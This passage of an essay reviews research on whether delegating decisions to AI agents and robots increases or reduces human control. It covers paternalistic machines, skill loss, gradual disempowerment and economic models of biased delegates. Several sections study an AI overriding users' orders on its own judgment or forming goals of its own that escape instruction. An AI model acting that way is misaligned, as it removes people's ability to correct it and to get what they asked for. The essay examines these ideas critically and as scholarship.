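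The two experiments may differ because of how well people could express what they wanted. A joystick conveys a person's intended direction accurately, so help from the robot can feel like interference. When the input is a noisy brain signal, the person may need the same help to carry out their intention. If so, delegation increases people's control most when they have trouble controlling the machine directly.

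Neither experiment recruited the disabled people such robots are meant for, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results to that group. They do describe two earlier studies that included disabled people. In one, people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of an assistive robot with full automation over three weeks. Automation took much less effort, but at the end participants were on average more satisfied with manual control. In the other, people with mobility impairments tried several ways of being fed by a robot and tended to prefer those that took more effort and left them more control. There is less evidence on older people, since only about two of Collier's 24 participants were 66 or over.

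These studies support the claim that disabled people can gain control by directing a robot. But some of the people who would benefit most from automation preferred to do more of the work themselves, so the studies do not support giving the robot as many decisions as possible.

### The objection that this case counts only outcomes

A critic could say that all these arguments are about what people get and leave out who decides. If a patient's carers meet every need before she notices it, she has whatever she wants, but it would be odd to say that she is in control.

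Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio can agree, since they deny that people control lights they merely happen to like. Chin and colleagues can too, because their definition requires people to set goals as well as achieve them. On either account, the patient would gain control only if she could decide what her carers did and change her mind later. People also seem to care who starts the delegation. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students using an AI agent, cites research in which people felt more in control when they chose to delegate, whereas delegation that the system started could provoke resistance.

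The objection is harder to answer when people want to do the thing themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people make separate judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely they should stay involved and who should make the consequential decisions. Their judgements also reflected how much they valued taking part in an activity. A man who loves cooking could tell a kitchen robot exactly what to make and stop it whenever he liked, but he still wouldn't get to cook, which is what he wanted. Even if a defender of delegation counted his cooking as an outcome, a robot could not produce it for him.

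## The case that delegation decreases control

The man who loves cooking can at least see the kitchen robot and send it away. Critics of delegation worry about people who can't do that because they don't notice the machine, can't overrule it, have forgotten how to manage without it, or live in a society where their refusal would make no difference. Most of the losses of control Brey describes come from machines that misread their users or serve somebody else, but the critics' arguments can also apply to a machine that works exactly as its designers intended.

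### What people do not notice

Designers of ambient intelligence wanted computers to disappear into the surroundings. Crutzen (2006), in *Invisibility and the Meaning of Ambient Intelligence*, objects that people cannot question or redirect what they do not notice. People may not notice a machine because it is physically hidden, like a sensor inside a wall, and walking past it may set off an action they never meant to request. A machine in plain sight can also become "mentally" invisible once people get used to it and stop thinking about it.

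Crutzen, a computer scientist, calls a less obvious kind of invisibility "methodical". Designers sort users into types and build their assumptions about them into the product. The designers of a heating system might assume, for example, that every resident either works by day or stays at home. A nurse on rotating shifts fits neither type, and she can't tell from the display that this is why her bedroom is cold. Crutzen adds that designers may not notice such assumptions either, because the assumptions come with the standard methods of their profession.

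This matters for control because, in Crutzen's view, people have to doubt an arrangement before they can change it. She takes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that people notice a tool when it fails, is missing or gets in their way. A system that never does any of these gives its users no occasion to doubt it, so the technology is more of a danger to control when it works well than when it fails. For example, a heating system that is nearly always right may determine what counts as a comfortable temperature for twenty years, because its users have little reason to think about it.

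Crutzen thinks the off-switch that Ducatel and colleagues asked for is not enough, because it only lets people turn the technology on or off, and in a public place it is unclear who would be allowed to press it. She wants people to have many ways of changing what the technology does.

Crutzen's own article contains much of the best reply. Without routines, people would have to decide about everything at every moment, and constant doubt would leave them unable to act. They also adapt their tools in ways that designers never foresaw, and often forget that they have done so. Antilock brakes are a good example of harmless invisibility. Drivers rarely think about them, but a warning light comes on if the system fails. This suggests that people need to be able to notice a machine when it matters, but can ignore it the rest of the time. Crutzen similarly recommends "slow technology", which gives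 people the chance to learn how a device works and why, and household systems that people assemble themselves from simpler parts.

Her argument mainly concerns supervisory control, because nobody can adjust a setting without knowing that it exists. A resident who happens to like the hidden setting still has no control over the outcome. So control falls when people do not know that they can intervene. But designers can make a machine's choices easy to find, so the argument does not show that delegation always reduces control.

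### Rules without an override

A driver who hasn't fastened her seat belt can put up with the beeping and drive on, but not if the car won't start until she buckles up. Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) coined the term in the title of their paper, *Technology paternalism*, for the possibility that autonomous machines will subject people to their rules. Paternalism ordinarily means overriding someone's wishes for their own good. According to Nova (2008), in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, Spiekermann and Pallas add to this idea that the machine acts without a person behind each action and that people may be unable to overrule the rules in its code.

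The second feature makes the machine worse than a human paternalist in one respect. A police officer who stops a man for driving without a seat belt may let him go on if she sees he is taking an injured child to hospital. A lock makes no such exception unless its designers thought of it beforehand.

Spiekermann and Pallas suggest a general "right for the last word", which would let people overrule the machines around them. This right would be hard to implement. They point to a proposed driver assistance system whose engineers wanted drivers to be able to overrule it, but also wanted it to be capable of any manoeuvre by itself. They also cite a Saab concept for an alcohol lock-out to discourage drink-driving. A drunk driver with the last word could start the car anyway, so the right would need exceptions, and somebody would have to choose them. Nova identifies a further tension between control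 and "calm" technology, which stays at the edge of people's attention. A house that asked its occupants to approve every action would keep interrupting them.

Brey discussed the seat belt in a separate 2006 paper on technologies that steer behaviour. He accepted that such a mechanism might not infringe basic freedom rights, but imagined others that would, such as a navigation system that puts parts of a town off-limits whenever the city government wishes, or a car that starts only if a camera judges the driver to be male. These devices all work in much the same way, checking a condition and operating only if the driver meets it. Whether someone objects to them therefore depends heavily on the rule and who made it, as well as on the lack of an override.

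Often that is not the person who has to obey. Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, studied the idea of technology paternalism through fieldwork in British road maintenance and construction. They suggest that the industry's paternalistic talk about health and safety is central to making the new devices seem legitimate. An employer who introduces such a device delegates the enforcement of a rule, and the worker loses the chance to argue with a foreman. Control has moved from the worker to the employer, as it moved between the two residents who wanted different temperatures.

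The best reply is that people sometimes want a rule they cannot break. A woman who knows she is tempted to drive after drinking could have an alcohol lock fitted to her own car. The lock would give her less control when she is drunk but more control over what kind of driver she is, and it would make pedestrians safer. Voters could make the same choice for everybody. *Technology, Wellbeing, and Freedom*, an article on the history of utopian design, offers a more general reply based on the philosopher Michel Foucault. It treats freedom as the practice of shaping one's life in interaction with influences, so people can be free while being influenced. This is a good answer for the beeping car, because the driver can still do something in response, but a weaker one for a car that won't start.

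Under technology paternalism, users lose direct control and the ability to intervene, which is part of supervisory control. When users cannot override a machine's action, they have less control over that action by definition. It is still unclear how many machines will lack an override. Delegation does not require people to give up the final decision.

### The master who cannot do the work

An override is of little use to someone who no longer knows what to do after using it. *The tragedy of the master* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) argues that the main problem is that people remain the masters of robots, contrary to the old warning that robots will enslave people.

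Coeckelbergh draws his argument from the master and slave passage in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). The master seems independent because a slave does all the work, but he relies on the slave for everything he consumes, and even for his standing as a master. The slave, meanwhile, works on things and learns how they behave. Coeckelbergh argues that automation threatens to put people in the master's position and make them "vulnerable, alienated, and automated". They would depend on machines they cannot replace and lose touch with the things the machines handle for them.

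People who delegate a task can lose the skill they need to supervise it. Suppose a kitchen robot has baked all of a family's bread for fifteen years, and nobody in the house can tell by touch anymore whether dough has risen enough. If the robot breaks down, they have no bread. Even while it works, they are less able to correct it, because when a loaf comes out heavy, they know they dislike it but not what to tell the robot to change.

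This directly challenges Tennenhouse, who wanted people to move "above the loop" and supervise. Coeckelbergh considers the objection that masters still have work to do, because they must keep the automation running. He replies that work, in the relevant sense, means mixing one's labour with nature. Monitoring a machine doesn't count, though repairing it does, because repair requires practical knowledge of how things behave. He is less worried about machines that leave most of the action to people. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot is still operating, and a robot on another planet can bring people closer to things they could not otherwise touch.

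In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher expects robots and AI to reduce people's need and desire to act as moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do. People are also moral patients, whom others can benefit or harm. Danaher thinks they will remain both, but he compares agency to a muscle that may waste away without exercise. He gives the example of the film *Wall-E*, in which well-meaning robots carry passengers around on motorised chairs and supply all the food and entertainment they want. He worries about people's control over their own judgement as well as their practical skill, because people who no longer form plans have little for their machines to carry out.

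One reply is that people have always depended on the work of others. Crutzen quotes the philosopher Naomi Scheman, who thought it impossible for everyone to learn enough to keep their cars running, bake their bread and cure their illnesses. Someone who cannot bake is not in the baker's power if there is another baker nearby. People may also use the time they save by delegating to learn something else. Dependence becomes a serious loss of control when there is no alternative, or when so few people still have a skill that nobody can check the machine's work.

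Coeckelbergh also questions thinking about technology in terms of masters and slaves. He finds it most useful for what it reveals about relations between people, including power and unemployment. *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) disputes Hegel's reasoning on other grounds. It argues that the main thing wrong with masters is that they dominate slaves, not that their mastery defeats itself. Although the article is about Hegel, its argument is a problem for Coeckelbergh's use of him, because a bread machine is not a victim of domination. For machines, that leaves only the claim that mastery defeats itself, which the article disputes.

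One factual claim is that people who stop doing a task get worse at doing it and at judging how well it is done. This claim does not depend on Hegel's story of the master. If it is true, delegation reduces people's future direct control and makes their supervision less effective, though their control over outcomes may stay high for as long as the machine works. The story cannot show how far skills decline, so that has to be measured.

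### Machines with goals of their own

Coeckelbergh's masters can still give orders, but Riegler argues in *The paradox of autonomy* that machines could become so independent that orders would no longer work. He notes that robots in homes need considerable freedom to act without instruction, partly because people are less predictable than objects. The more freedom engineers give these robots, the closer the robots come to being machines that nobody can use for a purpose.

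Riegler's argument depends on the difference between choosing steps and choosing goals. A robot lawnmower finds its own way around the garden, but its designers decided that it should cut grass. An animal acts to keep its own condition within certain limits, for example by drinking when it is thirsty, and no designer gave it that goal. Riegler thinks a truly independent machine would resemble the animal. An instruction would change something inside the machine, but the machine's own organisation would determine what changed, so the person giving the instruction could not specify the result.

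People also could not easily work out a machine's internal organisation by watching it. Riegler imagines a sealed box with only four inputs, four internal states and four outputs. There are about four billion ways to wire it, and an observer might have to test all of them to find the one that produced the recorded behaviour.

Riegler then raises an objection to his own view. People have already learned to use creatures with goals of their own, such as the horses they ride. But he notes, citing Jared Diamond, that people have domesticated only 14 of 148 mammals. Suitable animals must, among other things, have a pleasant disposition, not panic easily and live in a hierarchy that a human can lead. Horses meet these conditions, unlike zebras. Machines share no ancestry with people, so they might meet none of them.

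The comparison is less discouraging than Riegler suggests, because engineers can decide what to build, while people who wanted to ride zebras had to work with the temperament zebras already had. Today's AI agents are also closer to the lawnmower, at least by design, since the user sets their goals.

If machines formed goals independently of people, instructing them would fail and people would lose most of their supervisory control. But such a machine would no longer be acting on anyone's behalf, so it would not be exercising delegated authority. Riegler's paradox is a reason for engineers to be careful about how much independence they give a machine, but it does not show that delegating a task always reduces control.

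### Many sensible delegations

The arguments so far concern loss of control by people who use a machine or work under one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small steps, without any sudden seizure of power by AI. In the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they call this an existential risk.

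The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people to function. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers. A government that treats its population badly enough may face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. This check isn't written into any constitution, so it can disappear without anyone voting to repeal it.

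Kulveit and colleagues expect people's influence over governments and markets to weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. They compare a government in this position to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil. Because such a state depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, it has less reason to respond to their demands. Voting might continue, but politicians could ignore voters between elections at less risk to themselves. Consumers would also have less influence if their wages fell.

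Firms could end workers' influence through choices that are each sensible on their own. Suppose a thousand firms of equal size employ a country's entire workforce. A firm that replaces its staff with AI removes a thousandth of the wages that the state can tax and a thousandth of the workers who could go on strike. That firm keeps all the savings, while a firm that refuses may lose customers to cheaper competitors. Once all thousand firms have replaced their staff, there are no wages to tax and nobody left to strike, although no firm set out to end the workers' influence.

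The problem would remain even if every AI system did what its owner asked. 80,000 Hours' summary, *Gradual disempowerment*, stresses that the argument does not depend on AI systems seeking power. Fixes can also move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would depend on the companies for revenue, and its citizens would depend on the state.

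Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence from an absolute one. In a relative loss, people have a smaller share of influence but may still live well, perhaps better than before. In an absolute loss, they can no longer get even what they need.

This argument concerns collective control over outcomes. Chin and colleagues point out that control always belongs to someone, so both sides of the debate could be right. A family might have more control over its meals, heating and spare time than any family before it, yet belong to a population with hardly any say over its laws. Defenders of delegation tend to add up the gains of individual users, which would miss this loss.

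In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences offers the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He thinks they treat technology as the cause of change and society as passive. In their account, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and he finds hardly any forces pushing the other way. He expects people to resist, as they have before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

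Jedlička also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union's protections for workers may soften the shock, China's ruling party can restrict how companies use AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He adds that people act on what they expect, so fear of powerful AI could disrupt politics before such AI exists, and might lead governments to prevent its development. He calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity". If he is right, a warning like that of Kulveit and colleagues could help prevent the outcome it predicts.

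His examples of resistance offer limited reassurance. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of need to disappear. Strikes are therefore good evidence that people can resist while their labour still matters, but not that they could do so afterwards. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues say too little about conflict, but he notes that they expect a security apparatus strengthened by AI to hold off a revolution.

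The political influence of retired people is harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. Most retired people do no paid work, yet governments in many democracies try hard not to offend them, which suggests that votes can protect a group even when nobody needs its labour. A defender of the paper could answer that retired people vote in a system that still depends on younger people's work. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost no one's work was needed, so neither view has been tested.

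Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and Jedlička accepts that some paths may lead to the disempowerment they describe. Both therefore think a collective loss of control is possible but avoidable. They disagree about how likely people are to resist. The outcome depends largely on whether people resist while institutions still need them.

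## The view that it depends on the terms of delegation

The arguments for both answers come with conditions. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept that people control automatic lights only if they can reverse the decision to install them, and an alcohol lock is easier to defend when the driver chose it. The third answer is that such conditions determine whether delegation increases or decreases control. Philosophers and engineers have proposed conditions for good delegation, and economists and computer scientists have calculated when handing over a decision gets people closer to what they want.

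### Deciding what to delegate

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who work on the ethics of technology, proposed in 2019 that people should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves and which they delegate. They may hand a decision to a machine when there is a strong reason to, such as better results, but they must be able to take it back. A family that lets its refrigerator order milk but not wine, and can stop it at any time, keeps this power even though the refrigerator now decides when to buy milk.

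The condition explains why the same device can be acceptable in one case and objectionable in another. The woman who fits an alcohol lock to her own car has decided what to delegate, but a road worker whose employer fits a monitoring device hasn't made that decision and can't remove the device.

The power to take a decision back may be of little use in practice. Coeckelbergh's masters may dismiss their machines whenever they like, but can no longer do the work themselves. A contract can also make the power hard to use. Tomašev and colleagues want users of AI agents to be able to withdraw consent at any time, but "subject to agreement terms or exit penalties". If leaving a grocery service costs 300 dollars, the family still has the right to do its own shopping, but the fee gives it a good reason to stay with the service.

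Software can also take over the decision about what to delegate. Want and colleagues hoped that computers would involve their users only in critical decisions, but someone or something has to decide which decisions are critical. If the software does, the user sees only the choices it passes on. She keeps more control if she sets a fixed rule, such as requiring the agent to ask before it spends more than 50 dollars. But a fixed rule will miss some important decisions, such as whether to buy a cheap snack that contains peanuts when she is allergic to them.

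### Meaningful human control

Under another proposal, people control a machine if its behaviour depends on human reasons, even when nobody is operating it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and it was central to United Nations talks a year later. Governments broadly accepted the ideal without agreeing on what it required.

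The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these requirements into two conditions for machines, called tracking and tracing.

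*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, especially moral ones, and to the facts that bear on them. The heating system that keeps a feverish resident's room at 19 degrees does not track her reason for wanting it warmer. One that warms the room when she is ill tracks that reason, even though she never touches a control. Tracking therefore resembles control over outcomes.

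*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it does and what effects it may have. That person must also understand their own part in those effects and how others could reasonably react to them. Responsibility can extend to earlier choices, as when someone who encouraged a driver to drink shares the blame for the crash. The condition does not require anyone to explain each decision, so the refrigerator that orders two hundred bottles of Chardonnay for no stated reason could meet it if its designers knew that such orders were possible and accepted responsibility for them.

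These conditions show how people can control a machine without operating it, but they do not guarantee that the user has control. The system may track the reasons of its designers or of the legislators who regulate it. A car that won't start until the driver buckles up tracks lawmakers' reasons for wanting fewer deaths, and the engineers who understand it are easy to find, so it seems to meet both conditions. A defender could say that the car fails the tracking test if it ignores an emergency, but a car that recognised every emergency would be under meaningful human control and could still leave an ordinary driver with no say.

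Liu and Xu also regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient, since a system that meets the conditions could still pursue harmful ends. The two conditions were a response to the worry that nobody would be answerable for what autonomous weapons did, and they suit that problem better than Brey's question of how much control users gain or lose.

### Matching the terms to the task

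Liu and Xu turn the ideal into rules that depend on risk. For routine tasks such as data entry, they would let AI decide alone. For moderate-risk tasks, such as recommending products or moderating online content, AI may propose a decision but a person must supervise. For surgical robots and weapons, AI may only support a person who makes the final decision. The system must also act on that decision. If a doctor rejects a diagnosis, for example, the system must let her change it and must then use the changed version.

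The rule for high-risk tasks is too simple if it applies to every step. Antilock brakes protect lives, yet no driver could approve each change in brake pressure. Liu and Xu recognise the general problem, citing Boardman and Butcher's finding that requiring too much human input can cause delays and mistakes. A rule based on risk must therefore also specify which part of a task the person should decide.

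Besides a task's risk and reversibility, Tomašev and colleagues consider how uncertain its outcome is, how easily someone can check it, and how far success is a matter of taste. If nobody can check a task's result, they propose that the agent should keep splitting the task until each part is small enough to verify. Agents could have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but for high-stakes work they would get access only for as long as the task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. They would always need confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

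People tend to accept automated suggestions without much thought, so Tomašev and colleagues also propose adding "cognitive friction", meaning steps that force the person to think. The software would carry out low-stakes or predictable tasks without interruption, but when uncertainty was high or something unexpected happened, it would ask the person to give a reason or to step in. A refrigerator built this way would reorder milk without asking but would ask about the Chardonnay, and might require more than a tap on "OK".

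Too much friction in the approval process weakens the control it is meant to protect. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people start approving constant requests by habit. They also warn against putting a person in the process merely to take the blame. Someone who approves three hundred requests a day formally supervises the system but has very little control over it.

Friction that depends on uncertainty poses a harder problem, because the software has to recognise when it is uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An overconfident agent would ask too few questions and leave out some of the most important ones. Friction that depends on the stakes is more reliable in this respect, since a rule about large payments or irreversible actions works however confident the agent is.

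### When a biased delegate is worth having

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which a manager can keep a decision or leave it to a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that the manager does better to delegate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, worked through a simple case with exact numbers, using financial advisers as the example.

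Suppose a woman has to decide what share of her savings to put into a fund. As far as she knows, the right share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. An AI agent knows the right share, but its maker earns a commission, so the agent prefers to exceed that share by an amount *b*. Her loss is the square of the difference between the share invested and the right share, so doubling the error quadruples her loss.

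If she decides alone, the best she can do is invest half, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the agent always invests *b* too much, and her loss is *b*². With a bias of 0.1, or ten percentage points, her loss is 0.010. Delegating gives her a smaller loss than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29, where *b*² equals 1/12.

She could also ask the agent for advice and decide herself. This wastes information, though it seems safer. If she believed the agent's figures, it would add 0.1 to each of them. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would add more. Exact figures would soon be useless to her, so she can rely only on rough messages. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative advice the agent can credibly give is whether the right share is above or below 0.3. She then invests the midpoint of the range, which is 0.65 if the share is above 0.3 and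 0.15 if it is below. The agent has no reason to lie, because when the right share is exactly 0.3 it prefers to invest 0.4, which is equally far from both. Her average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from delegating.

She can also delegate within a limit. In Ottaviani's example, the best limit is a cap of 1 − *b* on the share the agent may invest, and it reduces the loss to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. The formulas give these average losses:

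| Bias *b* | Decide alone | Ask advice, then decide | Delegate freely | Delegate with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The row for a bias of 0.3 supports the third answer particularly well. The woman does worse by delegating freely than by deciding in ignorance, but the agent is well worth using if she caps its investments at 0.7. A cap keeps delegation worthwhile until the bias reaches 0.5. To set the right cap, however, she has to know how biased the agent is, and a firm that earns commissions may not tell her.

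The numbers also depend on her knowing nothing herself. If she could judge the right share with a typical error of 0.05, her loss from deciding alone would be 0.0025, and delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.1 would make it four times as large. Most people know much better whether they are cold than how to invest, so a bias they could accept in a savings agent may be too large in a heating system.

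Ottaviani finds that advice can be better than free delegation when the agent is equally likely to be biased upwards or downwards and the person cannot tell which.

### Vetoes and trusting users

Dessein also concluded that keeping a veto over the delegate's choices typically makes the manager worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to contradict Floridi and Cowls.

To see how this can happen, suppose the woman has the even stronger power to change each of the agent's choices after seeing it. If the agent invests 0.6 and she knows its bias is 0.1, she works out that the right share is 0.5 and changes the investment. An agent that expects this will invest more than 0.6, and she will then have to correct for that too. Its choices have become a form of advice, so her loss rises from 0.010 to 0.031. She gained from delegating because she was committed to leaving the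 agent's choices alone.

This argument against overrides is weaker for household machines. The loss arises because the delegate anticipates the veto and adjusts its choices. A heating system on a fixed schedule doesn't do this, although an agent might if its maker trained it on which proposals users accept. The agent in the example also never breaks down or misunderstands an instruction, but breakdowns and misunderstandings are two of the main reasons for having an override. Someone could also keep the power that Floridi and Cowls care about without having a veto over each decision. For example, they could leave an agent's individual trades alone and still dismiss it at the end of the year.

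In Ottaviani's model, a person's loss can also depend on what other users do. Suppose half of an adviser's clients follow its recommendations exactly, half know about its bias, and the adviser can't tell them apart. With a bias of 0.1, it will recommend investing 0.2 too much. The clients who know about the bias subtract 0.2 and lose nothing. The trusting clients lose 0.040 each, four times what they would lose if every client were trusting. Teaching some users to be careful can therefore make things worse for those who are not. If this carries over to AI agents, terms of delegation that rely on the user's vigilance could protect some people but leave others worse off.

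### Adding the delegate's mistakes

The savings agent knows the right answer, but real machines make mistakes. The following extension is only an illustration and does not come from Dessein. Suppose the agent's estimate of the right share is correct on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of *s*. The average loss from delegating is then:

loss = *b*² + *s*²

With a bias of 0.1 and errors of 0.25, delegating produces a loss of 0.073, still slightly less than the 0.083 from deciding alone. A small increase in errors, to 0.3, raises the loss to 0.100 and makes delegating worse.

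The two terms correspond roughly to two of the losses on Brey's list. The bias *b* stands for third-party interests, like those of a firm that earns a commission, and *s* stands for wrong inferences about what the user wants. But a heating system that assumes everyone prefers a warm bedroom has a bias even if nobody profits from it. The formula still shows why a machine has to be both loyal and accurate, since reducing one term to zero is no help if the other is 0.3.

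Mistakes do less damage when the delegate allows for them. In one version of Ottaviani's model, the delegate's information is right with probability *t* and otherwise worthless. The delegate knows *t*, but not which pieces of information are right. It therefore moves its choices towards the middle, and the loss from delegating becomes (1 − *t*²)/12 + *b*². Using an unbiased delegate of this kind is never worse than deciding in ignorance. Even with a bias of 0.1, the delegate is worth using if its information is right a little more than a third of the time. The agent with errors of 0.3 does so much worse because it acts on every estimate as if it were certain. Whether a machine allows for its own unreliability can therefore matter as much as how accurate it is.

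### When a machine should disobey

Even an unbiased machine has to work out what its user wants, and she may give it a bad order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) asks whether such a machine should follow every order or act on its own estimate of what she wants.

In their model, each option has measurable features. For a coffee, these might be its price and its taste. What the user wants is a set of weights on the features, and the weighted sum gives each option a score. She knows the weights, but the machine has to infer them from her orders. She tends to order the option with the highest score but sometimes makes mistakes, and bad mistakes are rarer than small ones:

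probability of ordering an option ∝ exp(score of the option / β)

She almost always orders the best option when β is close to zero, but her orders are nearly random when it is very large. After each order, the machine updates its estimate of the weights. It can then carry out the order or choose the option that is best according to its estimate.

Milli and colleagues proved that a machine with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of what the user wants, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the user never makes mistakes. The obedient machine uses only the user's latest order, while the estimating machine learns from all of them. If a user has ordered decaffeinated coffee on forty evenings and then taps the espresso next to it on the screen, the estimating machine may still make the decaffeinated one.

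In simulations with ten options and ten features, the machine's advantage grew as it learned, and it obeyed less often. In the long run, it followed an order only when the order was the best one. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from a disobedient machine, but the gain took longer to appear because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

The result can reverse if the model of the user's wishes leaves something out. Suppose a shop sells three coffees, and one is exactly halfway between the other two in both price and taste. The user orders that one because a farmers' cooperative grows it. If the machine scores coffees by weighting only price and taste, this coffee's score is always the average of the other two, so no set of weights makes it the best. The machine will treat every such order as a mistake and bring her something else.

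In the simulations, machines whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the machines more obedient, but they still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines models with too many features rather than too few.

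Milli and colleagues also designed a machine that can detect when its model is incomplete. The machine obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model can explain a single order taken by itself. A good model should nearly always do so. If it often fails, a feature is probably missing, and the machine keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this machine did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

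The theorem implies a drawback to the "right for the last word" that Spiekermann and Pallas proposed. A user whose machine always obeys keeps that right, but she also gets the espresso she ordered by mistake. A machine that overrules her may give her more control over outcomes, but it takes away her power to correct it. The choice is usually less stark than in the model, where the machine must either follow the order or ignore it. A real machine could ask, "Did you mean decaf?" This would prevent most of the mistakes and leave the decision with her, provided the machine did not ask about every cup.

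### What the models leave out

In all these models, a result is equally good whoever chose it. The investor's loss depends only on how far the investment is from the right share, and the coffee drinker's reward depends only on which coffee she gets. If the models also counted the value of deciding for oneself, the answer could easily change. At a bias of 0.1, delegating beats taking advice by about 0.021, so an investor who valued making the decision at more than that should take the advice and decide. The models also leave out the effort of deciding, which would favour delegation.

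They also treat what people want as fixed. If a savings agent gradually persuaded the woman to prefer riskier investments and then bought them for her, the formula would measure only how well the purchases matched her new preferences.

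## Whether giving up control means giving up autonomy

Brey thinks people can lose freedom even to a machine that makes no mistakes, serves nobody else and does whatever they tell it. The freedom he has in mind is autonomy, which he understands as the ability to construct one's own goals and values, and the freedom to make decisions and act on them. He thinks people need autonomy to have a life they find meaningful. He also agrees with the philosopher Gerald Dworkin that people who do not govern themselves cannot take part as equals in moral life.

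### The argument from deference

Brey's reasoning is only a few sentences long, but it can be set out in steps:

1. People are free in their judgement only if they settle for themselves what they want and what to decide.
2. People who rely on a machine's judgement about these things let another intelligent agent settle them.
3. So people who rely on such a machine lose some freedom, even if it is right and obedient.

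The machine's accuracy and obedience make no difference to the argument because neither premise is about them. An adviser who decides all of a king's opinions rules the king, even if the adviser is obedient.

Brey puts the argument cautiously, writing that "it could be argued". He first describes people who rely on the machine's judgement, but then calls the machine a kind of master if it merely has the ability to tell them what they want. Many people have sisters who can do that without being their masters, so the argument is more plausible if it concerns reliance.

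Brey concedes that a correct inference can improve people's self-understanding. This narrows the second premise, because hearing the machine's opinion then cannot be what takes away autonomy. Suppose an assistant notices that a man who calls himself a keen cyclist has turned down his club's last eleven rides, and it tells him that he no longer enjoys cycling. He may think back over those Sundays, remember being relieved each time, and leave the club. The assistant has then given him evidence that helped him know himself better. Or he may leave simply because the assistant is usually right about him. He hears the same opinion and leaves the club in both cases, but only in the second has he let the machine decide what he wants.

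### Three people and their evenings

Philosophers disagree about whether that kind of reliance reduces autonomy, and three imaginary cases help show where they disagree. In each case, a person has an AI agent that plans their free evenings by buying tickets, booking tables and inviting friends. All three agents are accurate, loyal and obedient, and all three people enjoy their evenings.

- Nadia never asked for her agent. It came with her flat, started making plans, and guesses right.
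- Owen read about how his agent works, tried it for a month and kept it, because he would rather think about his painting than his diary. He reconsiders the decision every January.
- Ruth can cancel any plan with one tap. In four years she has never done so.

By the argument from deference, all three lose some freedom if they go along with what the agent thinks they would enjoy.

### Endorsing the arrangement

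Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt would treat Owen differently from the other two. Both hold, roughly, that people govern themselves when they reflect on the desires they act on and endorse them. According to Vice's (1999) thesis on Dworkin, he sets two conditions. A person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and she must have procedural independence, meaning that nothing has influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to her.

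The classic example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. While the song lasts, he has no direct control over anything, but he is carrying out his own plan. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler gives the more everyday example of tennis players who spin a racquet to decide who serves first, deliberately giving up control over the result to get an outcome they want. He calls this "meta-autonomy".

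If Dworkin is right, the first premise of the argument from deference is false, because people can govern themselves by choosing who will settle a question for them. Owen has done this with his plans for Tuesday, which he has decided are not worth his attention.

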